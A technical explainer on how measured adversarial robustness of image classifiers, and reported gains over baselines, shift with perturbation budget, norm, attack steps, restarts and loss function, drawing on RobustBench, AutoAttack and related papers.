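# How adversarial robustness results depend on attack strength, architecture and loss weighting

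## What a robustness measurement is and what it depends on

Adversarial robustness is a machine-learning model's ability to keep giving correct outputs when someone deliberately alters its inputs to make it fail. Much of the research concerns image classifiers, which are networks that assign each image to one of a fixed list of classes. To measure a classifier's robustness, researchers run an attack algorithm on each image in a test set and calculate the percentage that the model still classifies correctly. This percentage depends on both the model and the attack. The network's size, the training procedure and random variation between training runs also affect it.

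### Adversarial examples and threat models

The altered input is called an adversarial example, which *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (Carlini, Athalye and colleagues, 2019) defines as an input that an adversary designs to make a machine-learning system err. *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy, 2014) gives the best-known case, a photograph of a panda altered so that GoogLeNet, a classifier of the time, labelled it a gibbon. An ordinary digital image stores the brightness of each colour at each pixel as a whole number from 0 to 255, so the smallest change it can record is 1/255 of the range. The panda perturbation moved the values up or down by about one step, which is too little for a viewer to notice.

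Goodfellow and colleagues explained the effect with a linear model, which multiplies each input value by a weight and adds up the results. If the attacker moves every value by ε in the direction of its weight's sign, the sum grows by ε·m·n, where n is the number of input values and m is the average size of a weight. The images in CIFAR-10, a standard set of small pictures in ten classes, have 32 × 32 pixels in three colours, so n = 3,072. With ε = 8/255, the sum grows by about 96m, although each value moves by only about 3% of its range. They argued that deep networks behave linearly enough for the same attack to work.

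Testing a defence requires a threat model, a statement of what the attacker wants, knows and may change. An untargeted attacker tries to cause any wrong label, while a targeted attacker tries to cause a particular one. NIST (2025), the US standards institute, distinguishes white-box attacks, in which the attacker has full knowledge of the system, from black-box attacks, in which the attacker has little or no knowledge of it and can at most send queries and read the answers. Gray-box attacks cover the range between the two. Carlini and colleagues recommend white-box evaluation because a model that withstands a fully informed attacker also withstands an uninformed one, but the reverse does not follow.

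The limit on what the attacker may change is usually a distance. A norm measures the size of the perturbation, and the perturbation budget ε is the largest size allowed. The ℓ∞ norm is the largest change to any single value. Under an ℓ∞ budget of 8/255, a value of 120 may end up anywhere from 112 to 128, and every other value in the image may move just as far. The ℓ2 norm is the Euclidean length, the square root of the sum of squared changes. On a brightness scale from 0 to 1, an ℓ2 budget of 0.5 lets the attacker move one value by half its range, or all 3,072 values of a CIFAR-10 image by a little over 2/255 each. Interpreting ε therefore requires knowing the norm. It also requires knowing the scale, because papers write the same ℓ∞ budget as 8, 8/255 or 0.031. The value 0.031 is about 7.9/255, a difference small enough to ignore in most contexts, though the public leaderboard RobustBench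 notes it on one entry.

The usual budgets are conventions. *RobustBench* (Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues, 2020), the paper behind that leaderboard, fixed 8/255 in ℓ∞ and 0.5 in ℓ2 for CIFAR-10, and 4/255 in ℓ∞ for ImageNet, a collection of larger photographs. These thresholds came from earlier work, which chose them so that the true label should stay the same. *Is RobustBench/AutoAttack a suitable Benchmark for Adversarial Robustness?* (2021) objects that 8/255 is unrealistically strong, since even simple detectors catch nearly all of the resulting images. Carlini and colleagues concede that norm-bounded attacks match real threats poorly, but they expect a model that fails against them to fail against realistic attacks as well. The detection argument seems a fair objection to using the score to predict robustness in deployment. It matters less for comparing two models, provided that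 their ranking is the same at other budgets.

### How an attack searches

Once the budget is fixed, attacking becomes an optimisation problem. Let L be the loss, the number that training tries to make small and that grows as the model's output moves away from the correct label y. Let θ stand for the model's parameters, x for the image and δ for the perturbation. The attacker wants to

maximise L(θ, x + δ, y) over all δ with ‖δ‖ ≤ ε.

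*Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks* (Mądry, Makelov and colleagues, 2017) made projected gradient descent (PGD) the standard attack. Despite its name, PGD takes steps that increase the loss. For an ℓ∞ budget, it works as follows.

1. Start from a random point inside the budget, by adding to each value of the image a random amount between −ε and +ε.
2. Compute the gradient of the loss with respect to the image. Its sign gives, for each value, the direction (brighter or darker) that raises the loss. Move every value by a fixed step α in that direction.
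3. Project: pull any value that has gone further than ε from the original back to the edge of the budget, and keep all values within the valid brightness range.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 a set number of times, and give the final image to the classifier.

Suppose an image value is 120, with ε = 8 and α = 2, all in units of 1/255, and the random start moves it to 123. If the gradient keeps pointing upwards, the value goes to 125, 127 and then 129. The projection returns it to 128, where it stays unless the gradient changes sign. An older attack, the fast gradient sign method (FGSM) of Goodfellow and colleagues, takes a single step of size ε from the original image.

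PGD is not guaranteed to find the worst perturbation, because the loss has many local maxima within the budget. Mądry and colleagues restarted it from 100,000 random points for each of five images and found that the final losses clustered tightly, without outliers. They conjectured that no attack relying on gradients alone would do much better. Their evidence covers only the networks they tried, and a defence can distort the gradients that PGD uses. Attack effort is how hard an attack searches, which includes its steps, step size, restarts, loss function and number of queries. "Attack strength" below means budget and effort together.

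### Robust accuracy

Croce and colleagues define robust accuracy as the fraction of images that the model classifies correctly under every perturbation within the budget. The word "every" makes this impractical to compute: for budgets of the kind above, the problem is NP-hard even for networks with a single layer. What researchers report instead is accuracy under some attack A, which Dong, Fu and colleagues, in *Benchmarking Adversarial Robustness on Image Classification*, write as

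Acc = (1/N) · (number of test images xᵢ for which the model assigns A(xᵢ) its true label yᵢ).

Robust accuracy measured with an attack is an upper bound on the true robust accuracy, because an attack can fail on an image even when a harmful perturbation exists. For example, the CIFAR-10 model of Mądry and colleagues classified 87.3% of clean images correctly. At a perturbation budget of 8/255, the same network scored 56.1% against FGSM, 50.0% against seven steps of PGD and 45.8% against twenty. Its true robust accuracy is therefore at most 45.8%, and a later section discusses the difference between the measured and true values (the attack gap). Certification methods prove a lower bound, though it is often far below the true value.

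To make scores comparable, RobustBench uses AutoAttack, a fixed sequence of four attacks that needs no manual tuning. Each attack after the first runs only on the images that the model still classifies correctly after all earlier attacks.

### What training adds

Most robust models come from adversarial training, which puts the attack inside the training loop. Mądry and colleagues formulate it as a minimisation around the attacker's maximisation:

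minimise over θ the average of [ max over ‖δ‖ ≤ ε of L(θ, x + δ, y) ].

For each batch of training images, adversarial training runs PGD against the current network, then updates the network on the perturbed images with their correct labels. The training attack has its own budget, step size and number of steps, which may differ from those of the test attack. Adversarial training lowers accuracy on clean images. *VanillaBench* (2026) compares robust models with ordinarily trained ones of the same or a similar architecture and still finds a substantial loss. Its robust models for CIFAR-10 at 8/255 reach between 82% and 94% accuracy on clean images.

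In an earlier form of adversarial training, Goodfellow and colleagues minimised a weighted sum, α times the loss on clean images plus (1 − α) times the loss on FGSM images (α here is a weight, not a step size). They set α = 0.5 in all their experiments. This was their first guess, and it worked well enough that they saw no need to explore other values.

The same question of weights comes up when one network learns several tasks. Such a network usually has a backbone, the large shared part that turns an image into features, and on top of it one small head per task, which turns the features into that task's output. A driving model might have one head that labels road, cars and pedestrians and another that estimates distance. Training then minimises

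L_total = L_main + λ · L_aux,

where L_aux is the loss of the added, auxiliary task and λ its weight. With λ = 0 the auxiliary task has no influence and the model is the single-task baseline. With a larger λ the auxiliary task pulls harder on the backbone, and since the main task's output depends on the same backbone, its robustness can change even if the user throws the auxiliary head away after training.

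### The score as a function, and the gain

A measured robustness score R therefore has at least seven arguments:

R = R(budget, attack effort, architecture, training recipe, loss weights, test data, random seed).

A setting is one combination of values for the first five factors, which the experimenter chooses as part of the design. The test data and the seed add sampling noise.

Measured robustness depends on the perturbation budget, the attack's effort, the architecture and the training recipe. *Time-Efficient Evaluation and Enhancement of Adversarial Robustness in Deep Neural Networks* (2025) reports that PreActResNet-18, a small residual network, with PGD adversarial training has an accuracy under AutoAttack of 46.95% at a budget of 8/255 and 22.29% at 16/255. Attack effort differs even between current papers that use the same budget. *Auto-ART* (2026) runs 100 steps of 2/255 by default,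 whereas *Improving Adversarial Robustness via Activation Amplification and Attenuation* (2026) runs PGD with 20 and with 100 steps of 0.8/255, and adds AutoAttack. Architecture can determine whether adversarial training works at all. When Mądry and colleagues trained their smallest networks against PGD, the networks ended up predicting one fixed class for every image, although ordinary training of the same networks produced accurate classifiers. Extra training data also gives a clear advantage, so RobustBench marks every model that used it.

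One reason the test set matters is its size. Dong and colleagues used all 10,000 CIFAR-10 test images but only 1,000 from ImageNet. For a score near 50%, sampling error alone has a standard deviation of about 0.5 points with 10,000 images and 1.6 points with 1,000. The seed, which fixes the random choices in training such as the initial weights and the order of the images, can have a far larger effect. *Catastrophic Overfitting is Weight Drift the Training Loss Cannot See* (2026) describes an adversarial training method that uses little compute. Without an added safeguard, robustness collapses in about half of its training runs.

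Papers that propose a method mostly care about a difference. The gain is the proposed model's score minus the baseline's at the same setting s:

G(s) = R_proposed(s) − R_baseline(s).

Subtracting one model's result from another's removes only what affects both equally, and results from Dong and colleagues suggest that the settings can affect them differently. They attacked two well-known CIFAR-10 models, PGD-AT (the model of Mądry and colleagues) and TRADES (a later variant of adversarial training), at a fixed ℓ∞ budget of 8/255. In the table, BIM is PGD without the random start, and NES and NATTACK are black-box attacks that use the model's output scores.

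| Attack | PGD-AT | TRADES | Difference (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 87.3% | 84.9% | −2.4 |
| NES | 65.5% | 66.7% | +1.2 |
| FGSM | 56.0% | 60.9% | +4.9 |
| NATTACK | 48.6% | 55.8% | +7.2 |
| BIM | 48.3% | 56.8% | +8.5 |

TRADES is worse on clean images, barely better under NES and clearly better under BIM. A paper that used only NES would have reported about a seventh of the advantage measured under BIM. Dong and colleagues took both models from public releases, so the models may differ in more than their training loss. But every row compares the same two models, and the difference between them still changes by almost eleven points across the rows.

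Each model's accuracy under attack is an upper bound on its true robust accuracy, but the difference between two such scores is not a bound on the true gain. The measured gain is too large if the attack works less well on the proposed model than on the baseline, and too small if it works better.

Sensitivity analysis here means studying how G changes when its arguments change. One measurement of G is not enough, because a method with a real gain cannot add the same number of points at every attack budget. Carlini and colleagues point out that an attacker with an ℓ∞ budget of half the brightness range can turn any image plain grey. No model can then do better than guessing, so every gain must shrink to zero somewhere between the customary budget and that extreme, and it may change sign on the way. For architecture, training recipe and loss weights, no such argument fixes G even at an extreme,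 so its changes have to be measured. Yet a typical claim of improved robustness rests on a handful of settings, often at a single budget, which leaves open what the gain shows about other settings.

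## Perturbation size: accuracy curves and changing rankings

Researchers can find out how a gain depends on the perturbation budget, ε, by measuring both models over a range of budgets. *Adversarial Robustness Curves* (2019) proposed treating robustness as a function of ε. The plot of robust accuracy against ε is called the robustness curve.

### From one distance per image to a whole curve

For an image x, let d(x) be the size of the smallest perturbation that makes the model misclassify it, with d(x) = 0 if the model already gets the clean image wrong. An attacker with budget ε can succeed only if d(x) ≤ ε. Over N test images the curve is therefore

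ρ(ε) = (1/N) · (number of test images xᵢ with d(xᵢ) > ε).

Suppose five images have distances of 0, 2, 6, 10 and 14, in units of 1/255. The model classifies four correctly at ε = 0, three at 4/255, two at 8/255 and none at 14/255 or above. One distance per image is enough to draw the accuracy curve, which starts at the clean accuracy and never rises.

A minimum-norm attack searches for d(x) directly by changing the budget as it runs, whereas PGD maximises the loss within a fixed budget. Scionis, Melis and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Frontiers*, adapted a variant of PGD to adjust the budget for each image.

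1. Use the gradient to estimate how far away the nearest misclassified point lies, and take that distance as the first radius.
2. Take a PGD step and project the result back inside the radius.
3. If the model now misclassifies the image, keep the perturbation if it is the smallest found so far, and shrink the radius towards the size of the smallest one. Otherwise enlarge the radius.
4. Repeat, changing the radius by less and less, and return the smallest successful perturbation.

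Fixed-budget attacks can produce the same curve with more computation. The simplest way is to run the attack again at every budget, but Carlini and colleagues point out that a binary search for each image takes less computation. Finding d(x) among 64 possible budgets then takes six runs instead of 64. Neither kind of attack can find a distance smaller than the true one, so the measured curve lies on or above the true curve at every ε. Carlini and colleagues also advise extending the plot until accuracy reaches zero. An attack with an unlimited budget should always succeed, so if accuracy never reaches zero, the researchers are applying the attack incorrectly.

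### Crossing curves and their areas

In a hypothetical example, model A scores 80% on clean images and loses 5 points for every 1/255 of perturbation budget, while model B scores 70% and loses 3.5 points. A leads 60% to 56% at 4/255, but B leads 42% to 40% at 8/255. The accuracy curves cross at a budget of k/255 where 80 − 5k = 70 − 3.5k, so k ≈ 6.7. A paper proposing B, with A as its baseline, would correctly report a gain of 2 points at 8/255 and a loss of 4 points at 4/255.

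One way to avoid choosing a budget is to compare the areas under the curves. A's curve reaches zero at 16/255, so its area is ½ × 16 × 80 = 640. B's reaches zero at 20/255 and has an area of ½ × 20 × 70 = 700. These areas have a simple interpretation. Divided by 100, the area under a complete curve is the average of d(x) over the test images, so an average image needs a perturbation of 6.4/255 to fool A and 7/255 to fool B. (The five distances above also average 6.4.)

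The area under the curve still depends on the largest budget tested. B is less accurate than A at every budget below 6.7/255, so its area starts to catch up only at larger budgets. If the researchers stop at 8/255, A has the larger area, 480 to 448. B has the larger area only if they continue past about 13.3/255.

Dividing by clean accuracy can change the ranking again. *The Effects of Image Distribution and Task on Adversarial Robustness* (2021) defines such a score as the average relative change in accuracy between two chosen budgets, where 0 means no loss. Between 0 and 8/255, A scores −0.25 and B scores −0.20. A has the larger area over this interval, but B has the better score because it loses a smaller share of its starting accuracy, which is lower than A's.

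### Crossings in trained networks

Dong and colleagues called for accuracy curves in 2020, after testing 16 defences with 15 attacks. One of their examples compares TRADES and PGD-AT, the CIFAR-10 models from the previous section. Against white-box attacks, TRADES is more accurate than PGD-AT at ε = 0.05 but less accurate at ε = 0.15. In the usual units these budgets are about 13/255 and 38/255, so TRADES keeps its lead well past the customary 8/255, and the change in ranking matters only to someone who expects much larger perturbations.

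Accuracy curves can also cross within the usual range of perturbation sizes. Risse, Göpfert and Göpfert (2020), in *How to compare adversarial robustness of classifiers from a global perspective*, measured five CIFAR-10 networks with the same small architecture. Their results are shown below, converted from error rates to robust accuracy.

| Training method | 1/255 | 4/255 | 8/255 |
|---|---|---|---|
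| Standard training | 40% | 1% | 0% |
| Adversarial training (AT) | 62% | 32% | 8% |
| Training on a provable bound (KW) | 57% | 43% | 27% |
| Margin regularisation with AT | 58% | 37% | 16% |
| Margin regularisation for several norms | 46% | 26% | 9% |

Adversarial training is the best method at 1/255 and the worst of the four robust methods at 8/255. As the perturbation grows, its 5-point lead over KW becomes a deficit of 11 points and then 19. The architecture is the same throughout, so the training methods must account for most of this change, although they did not all target the same threat model. The networks are weak by current standards, so the table is better evidence that a gain can reverse than of how often reversals happen.

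Two accuracy curves can in principle cross any number of times. Risse and colleagues prove that, for any two disjoint finite sets of budgets, there are data and two classifiers such that the first classifier is more robust at every budget in one set and the second at every budget in the other. Their proof places all the inputs on a line, with class 0 on the far left and class 1 on the far right. The first classifier's boundary is near class 0 and the second's is near class 1. Over the budgets concerned, the first curve then depends only on the positions of the class 0 points and the second only on those of the class 1 points, so both can be given almost any shape. Real data constrain the curves much more, but the theorem shows that a ranking at a few measured budgets does not in general hold at the budgets in between.

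Training at one budget may distort the curve. In models that Risse and colleagues tested on MNIST and Fashion-MNIST, two sets of small greyscale images, the slope changed at about ε = 0.1, the budget used in training. They suggest that this could be overfitting. Training gains nothing by moving the decision boundary much further from an image than the training budget, so many images may end up only slightly further from the boundary than that. A test at exactly that budget would then make the model look more robust to slightly larger perturbations than it is.

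How far the curve should extend depends on the data. Risse and colleagues computed the smallest ℓ∞ distance between two images of different classes in each of several datasets. For CIFAR-10 it is 0.27 of the brightness range, or about 69/255. Any classifier must trade accuracy against robustness from half this distance, about 34/255, because a perturbation of that size can turn either image into the one halfway between them, which can have only one label. Risse and colleagues put the threshold at the full distance. For a set of German traffic signs the smallest distance is 0.07, and half of that is about 9/255, so a budget of 8/255, which is modest for CIFAR-10, is close to the limit for the traffic signs.

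Even so, researchers usually measured robustness at a single perturbation budget. Risse and colleagues reviewed 22 robustness papers from three major conferences in 2019 and 2020 and found that 12 gave results at only one budget and five examined budgets extensively.

### RobustBench and its fixed budgets

RobustBench, the main public comparison, also uses one budget per leaderboard, ranking models by robust accuracy at the budgets given in the previous section. In 2026, *VanillaBench* counted 186 adversarially trained models among those it took from RobustBench. Mean robust accuracy is 53.4% for the 98 CIFAR-10 models under ℓ∞, 76.4% for the 20 CIFAR-10 models under ℓ2, 32.1% for the 38 CIFAR-100 models (similar images in 100 classes) and 46.7% for the 30 ImageNet models.

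A fixed budget makes progress easy to follow. When Croce and colleagues described RobustBench, the best CIFAR-10 model under ℓ∞ had a robust accuracy of 66.56% at a budget of 8/255. In April 2026, the top model on the leaderboard had 73.71% at the same budget. The leader on the CIFAR-100 leaderboard had 42.67%.

To keep the scores reliable, Croce and colleagues restrict which models may enter. They exclude classifiers that have zero gradients, make random choices, or run an optimisation loop for each prediction, because such designs often make standard attacks fail without making the model more robust. These rules address how well the attack works at 8/255, but not whether the models would rank in the same order at 6/255 or 12/255.

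### Thirty defences at many budgets

Scionis and colleagues examined that question on 30 defences, 20 for CIFAR-10 and 10 for ImageNet, most of them from RobustBench. They used 1,000 images for each model and norm. The four norms were ℓ0, which counts the changed values, ℓ1, which adds up the sizes of the changes, ℓ2 and ℓ∞. For each norm, they ran several minimum-norm attacks on each image and kept the smallest distance that any of them found.

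They then took the area under each model's curve and divided it by the area under a "defence frontier". The frontier is the curve of an imaginary model that is as robust on each image as the best real model is on that image. They call the ratio the Defense Optimality Index (DOI):

DOI = (area under the model's curve) / (area under the defence frontier).

Both areas are measured up to the budget at which the frontier reaches zero. Every model in the pool has also reached zero by then, so each area covers the whole curve and equals an average distance. For a given norm, ranking models by DOI is therefore the same as ranking them by average d(x).

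A model's DOI depends on which other models are in the pool. Suppose model A has distances of 4 and 10 on two images, and model B has 8 and 2. Their averages are 7 and 5. The frontier takes the larger distance on each image, 8 and 10, which average 9, so A scores 78% and B 56%. Adding a third model with distances of 20 and 1 raises the frontier's average to 15, and the scores of A and B fall to 47% and 33% although neither model has changed. DOIs are thus comparable only within the same pool, which is why Scionis and colleagues fix and release theirs. Adding a model can't change the order of the existing ones, provided that the attacks and images stay the same.

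They also ranked the models by robust accuracy under AutoAttack at ten values of ε to see how much the usual rankings depend on it. On CIFAR-10 under ℓ2, 17 of the 20 defences moved by at least five places over the range. On ImageNet under ℓ∞, all ten moved by at least two places.

Changes of rank can make small differences look large. At the ℓ2 benchmark budget of 0.5, seven of the CIFAR-10 models have robust accuracies between 62.2% and 66.7%, so a model can move six places by gaining less than 5 points. With 1,000 images, sampling error has a standard deviation of about 1.5 points at this level. But some reversals are too large to explain this way. At the same budget, model C19 has a robust accuracy of 70.3% and model C9 has 58.9%. C9 nevertheless has a slightly higher DOI, 60.4% to 59.5%, because its accuracy falls more slowly and the curves cross at a larger budget.

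The ImageNet count seems to conflict with a figure caption on curves that cross beyond the benchmark budget, where Scionis and colleagues describe one ImageNet pair as the only case they observed under ℓ∞. Part of the explanation is that the count covers rank changes across the whole range of budgets. Many of them could happen below 4/255, where robust accuracy is still close to clean accuracy.

Their tables, however, suggest that the caption misses some cases. Four other ℓ∞ pairs have one order at the benchmark budget and the opposite order by DOI:

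| Pair | Robust accuracy at the benchmark budget | DOI |
|---|---|---|
| C4 and C6 (CIFAR-10) | 67.9% and 66.7% | 83.8% and 87.7% |
| C20 and C17 (CIFAR-10) | 64.7% and 62.6% | 79.5% and 81.7% |
| I3 and I4 (ImageNet) | 54.1% and 51.3% | 75.0% and 79.5% |
| I2 and I1 (ImageNet) | 46.1% and 45.3% | 65.9% and 74.1% |

A model that is behind at one budget but has the larger total area must be ahead at some other budget, so the curves in each pair cross somewhere. The crossings could all lie below the benchmark budget, but this would require large leads there. The ImageNet model I9 gives a rough lower bound for I1's lead. I9 keeps 54.0% accuracy at 4/255, so the area under its curve is at least 4 × 54 = 216. Its DOI is 83.9%, so the frontier's area is at least 257. I1's advantage over I2 is 8.2% of that, or at least 21. If all the crossings were below 4/255, I1 would have to lead by more than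 5 points on average between 0 and 4/255, and then be behind at 4/255. This is possible, but it seems more likely that the caption uses a stricter definition of a crossing or is mistaken. In either case, the tables don't support the conclusion that ℓ∞ rankings are settled once the budget passes the benchmark value.

These rankings are also limited evidence about a method's gain over its baseline, because leaderboard models differ in architecture, data and training method all at once. A paper usually compares its method with a baseline that shares most of these, so the two curves may well be more similar in shape. The networks of Risse and colleagues are closer to this situation, and their order changed too.

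### Whether to fix the budget

The best argument for a single budget is that it makes results comparable across papers and years. A curve preserves this comparability if it includes the standard budget, but an index such as the DOI loses some of it because its value changes with the pool.

The computing time needed for accuracy curves is a weaker objection than it used to be. In 2020 Risse and colleagues listed the computation required for large models as a limitation of their proposal. Scionis and colleagues count each forward or backward pass through the model as a query, and use between 4,000 and 12,000 queries for a whole curve. AutoAttack needed up to 7,566 on the same models for one perturbation size. Scionis and colleagues also point out that testing can stop early if a new model's curve after 4,000 queries already lies below an older model's curve after 12,000. Further attacks cannot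 raise the new model's curve, so the comparison at 12,000 queries is already settled. This does not prove that the older model is more robust, because its curve is also only an upper bound and a better attack might lower it.

A third argument is that the threat should determine the budget. Croce and colleagues repeat the criticism that an earlier benchmark, DEEPSEC, used excessively large perturbations and tested models under threat models other than those they were trained for. A model's accuracy at 40/255 is of little interest if nobody claims that the model is robust at that size. This is a good argument against ranking by total area, which gives every budget up to the limit the same weight. In the invented example, a user who expects perturbations below 6/255 should choose A, although B has the larger area. Scionis and colleagues themselves say that the area does not show whether a model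 is better at small or large perturbations, and that the choice should depend on which matter for the application.

But the argument supports using a single perturbation budget only when the threat fixes one. In most research on image classifiers, 8/255 is a convention, and an attacker who could use 8/255 could usually use 7/255 or 9/255. An accuracy curve over the plausible range, with the standard budget marked, lets readers check whether the gain depends on the convention. The area under the curve is a useful summary if the upper limit of the range is given.

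### What a gain under one norm shows about another

Changing the norm changes which perturbations the attacker may use, as well as how many. At the usual CIFAR-10 budgets of 0.5 under ℓ2 and 8/255 under ℓ∞, the ℓ2 attacker can change a single value about 16 times as much as the ℓ∞ attacker can. But the ℓ∞ attacker can change every value by 8/255 at once, which gives a perturbation with an ℓ2 length of about 1.74, far over the ℓ2 budget. Complete robustness at 8/255 under ℓ∞ would guarantee robustness under ℓ2 only up to 8/255, or about 0.03.

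Switching from ℓ∞ to ℓ2 attacks can reverse a comparison between two linear classifiers. A linear classifier decides by the sign of w·x + b, where w is the vector of weights and b is a constant. Risse and colleagues use the fact that the distance from x to the decision boundary is |w·x + b| divided by a norm of w. This norm is the sum of the absolute weights for ℓ∞ attacks and the Euclidean length for ℓ2 attacks. For a classifier with only one non-zero weight, the two distances are equal. For a classifier with 3,072 equal weights, the ℓ2 distance is √3,072, or about 55, times the ℓ∞ distance. Going from ℓ∞ to ℓ2 therefore stretches the second classifier's accuracy curve by a factor of 55 along the perturbation-size axis and leaves the first unchanged. Each curve keeps its shape, but the points where they cross move and may disappear.

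Trained networks also show large reversals. The table gives the DOI for six of the CIFAR-10 models that Scionis and colleagues tested. Each norm has its own frontier, so the percentages are comparable only within a column.

| Model | Norm used in training | ℓ0 | ℓ1 | ℓ2 | ℓ∞ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| C6 | ℓ∞ | 36.0% | 25.5% | 54.2% | 87.7% |
| C12 | ℓ∞ | 41.2% | 31.6% | 60.5% | 78.0% |
| C10 | ℓ∞ | 23.5% | 24.2% | 56.4% | 70.7% |
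| C11 | ℓ2 | 50.1% | 64.1% | 82.0% | 54.5% |
| C8 | ℓ1 | 63.4% | 81.9% | 73.9% | 43.3% |
| C9 | ℓ1, ℓ2 and ℓ∞ | 64.6% | 60.0% | 60.4% | 45.6% |

C10 and C11 are the most informative pair because both are ResNet-18 networks from the same paper, trained for different norms. At the benchmark budgets, C10 is more accurate than C11 under ℓ∞ (57.4% against 44.0%) but less accurate under ℓ2 (65.3% against 77.1%). Under ℓ1, C10 reaches only 4.4%, against 43.6% for C11. Rankings also change between models trained for the same norm, such as C6 and C12. C6 is well ahead under ℓ∞ but behind under the other three norms. C9, which was trained for three norms together, does well under ℓ0 and ℓ1 but ranks only 15th of 20 under ℓ∞.

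On ImageNet, the rankings agree much more across norms. All ten models were trained for ℓ∞ robustness. The same five rank in the top half under ℓ0, ℓ1 and ℓ2, and four of those five also do under ℓ∞. The models vary widely in overall robustness, which probably makes their order less sensitive to the norm.

Dong and colleagues concluded that adversarial training against ℓ∞ attacks also provides robustness to ℓ2 attacks. This is compatible with the reversals above, because a trained model can keep some robustness under the new norm and still lose its lead over another robust model. A gain over an undefended baseline is therefore fairly likely to still be a gain under a second norm, but a lead of a few points over another adversarially trained model is little evidence of a lead under any norm other than the one tested.

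## Attack effort: steps, step size, restarts and choice of attack

The accuracy curves in the previous section are upper bounds, and their distance from the true curves depends on attack effort. At any fixed budget, therefore,

measured robust accuracy = true robust accuracy + A, with A ≥ 0,

where A is the attack gap. Subtracting this equation for the baseline from the same equation for the proposed model gives

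measured gain = true gain + (A_proposed − A_baseline).

When researchers compare two models, the attack gaps (measured minus true robust accuracy) cancel only if they are equal. For example, if a baseline has a true robust accuracy of 40% and an attack gap of 1 point, and a new model has a true robust accuracy of 39% and a gap of 6 points, the researchers would measure 41% and 45%. They would report a gain of 4 points, although the new model is 1 point worse.

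The attack gap is often larger for the proposed model than for the baseline. Carlini and colleagues point out that researchers have tuned existing attacks and their default settings only on existing defences. These attacks may work badly on a new defence, whereas the baseline is usually a familiar kind of model.

In *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, Croce and Hein (2020) measured how much this matters by attacking 49 published models again. The table compares the CIFAR-10 model of Mądry and colleagues with a 2019 model by Zhang and Wang, both at a perturbation budget of 8/255. APGD is a version of PGD that adjusts its step size automatically, and CE and DLR are two loss functions. FAB searches for the smallest successful perturbation, and Square is a black-box attack.

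| Attack | Mądry | Zhang and Wang | Difference (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| As originally published | 47.0% | 60.6% | +13.6 |
| APGD, CE loss | 44.8% | 64.4% | +19.7 |
| Square | 53.1% | 59.1% | +6.0 |
| APGD, DLR loss, untargeted | 46.0% | 49.0% | +2.9 |
| FAB, targeted | 44.8% | 38.5% | −6.3 |
| APGD, DLR loss, targeted | 44.3% | 37.3% | −7.0 |
| AutoAttack | 44.0% | 36.6% | −7.4 |

The budget and the two networks are the same in every row, yet the difference between the networks' scores ranges from +19.7 to −7.4 points. AutoAttack's scores are also upper bounds on robust accuracy, so the attack gap in the original evaluations was at least 24.0 points for the Zhang–Wang model and 3.0 for the Mądry model, ignoring that some papers used only part of the test set.

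This pair is an extreme case, but there are others like it. Croce and Hein list 24 other CIFAR-10 models at the same budget, and 16 of them had a higher published accuracy than the Mądry model. Under AutoAttack, seven of those 16 have lower accuracy than the Mądry model, including the two with the highest published scores (68.7% and 66.9%).

### Steps and step size

A PGD attack needs enough steps to use its whole budget ε. Under an ℓ∞ budget, each step of size α changes an image value by at most α, so K steps from the clean image change it by at most K·α. If K·α is smaller than ε, the projection back to the budget never changes the image, and the attack produces the same result for every budget above K·α.

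An attack with five steps of 1/255 can't move any value by more than 5/255. Its accuracy curve would therefore be flat from 5/255 onwards, with the same accuracy at 8/255, 12/255 and 16/255. A reader could easily mistake this for robustness to large perturbations.

With a random start, ε does affect the result, because it determines where the attack can begin. But a perturbation value that starts at −ε must move 2ε to reach the opposite edge, so an attack can reach every point in the budget from every start only if K·α ≥ 2ε. One of the 2026 papers from the first section uses 20 steps of 0.8/255, which just meets this condition at ε = 8/255.

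An attack needs more steps than the minimum required to reach the edge of the perturbation budget, because the gradient changes direction along the way. Carlini and colleagues say the number of steps needed is generally proportional to the budget and inversely proportional to the step size. An attack has converged when further steps no longer fool the model on more images. With a budget of 8/255 on CIFAR-10 or ImageNet, they expect white-box attacks to converge within 100 to 1,000 steps, although one defence took a million. Their test for convergence is to double the number of steps and see whether the attack's success rate rises.

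Accuracy can stop falling as steps are added because the attack is stuck, even when a stronger attack could lower it further. Croce and Hein ran 1,000 steps of PGD with momentum, which adds part of the previous move to each new one, at seven step sizes from 2ε down to ε/100. The loss levelled off after a few steps at all but the very small step sizes, and those did no better in the end. APGD reached a higher loss on every model in this comparison. The number of steps is therefore a poor measure of attack strength.

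### Restarts

A restart repeats the attack from a new random starting point, and the attack counts as successful if any run fools the model. If a single run succeeds on an image with probability p, at least one of r independent runs succeeds with probability 1 − (1 − p)^r. With p = 0.1 and ten runs, that probability is about 65%. Restarts make no difference for images where p is 0 or 1, so they help most when success depends on the starting point.

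Carlini and colleagues report that ten or more random starting points work well. Restarts can also make up for a less sophisticated attack. AutoAttack failed to lower a published score in only one case, where the original evaluation used PGD with 200 steps and 180 restarts. The published score was 52.81%, and AutoAttack's was 52.84%.

Random starts now seem to matter little for ordinary robust models. *Less is More?* (Melis, Scionis and colleagues, 2025) switched AutoAttack's random starting points on and off for three adversarially trained CIFAR-10 models, and the final success rate changed by about 0.1 points at most. The test compared one random start with one clean start, so it doesn't show how much 10 or 100 restarts would add.

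### Loss function and target

The loss function can matter more than the steps, step size and restarts together. A classifier computes a score z_i for each class, called a logit, and converts the logits into probabilities p_i that sum to 1. The usual loss is cross-entropy, −log p_y, where y is the true class. Its gradient with respect to the image is

(p_y − 1)·∇z_y + Σ p_i·∇z_i, summed over the other classes i ≠ y.

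When p_y is close to 1, every other p_i is close to 0, so all the terms in the gradient nearly vanish. For example, logits of 2, 1 and 0 give the first class a probability of about 67%. Multiplying them by 1,000 doesn't change the classifier's decisions, because the largest logit is still the largest. But the first probability becomes so close to 1 that a computer rounds it to exactly 1 and the gradient to exactly 0. PGD then has no direction to follow, although the same perturbations would still cause misclassification.

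Croce and Hein observed this in a published model with a clean accuracy of 81.3%. At a budget of 0.031, its accuracy was 79.7% under APGD with cross-entropy and 40.2% under AutoAttack. Dividing the logits by a constant before running ordinary PGD made that attack much more effective.

Their remedy is a loss that does not depend on the scale of the logits, the difference of logits ratio (DLR):

DLR = −(z_y − largest other logit) / (largest logit − third-largest logit).

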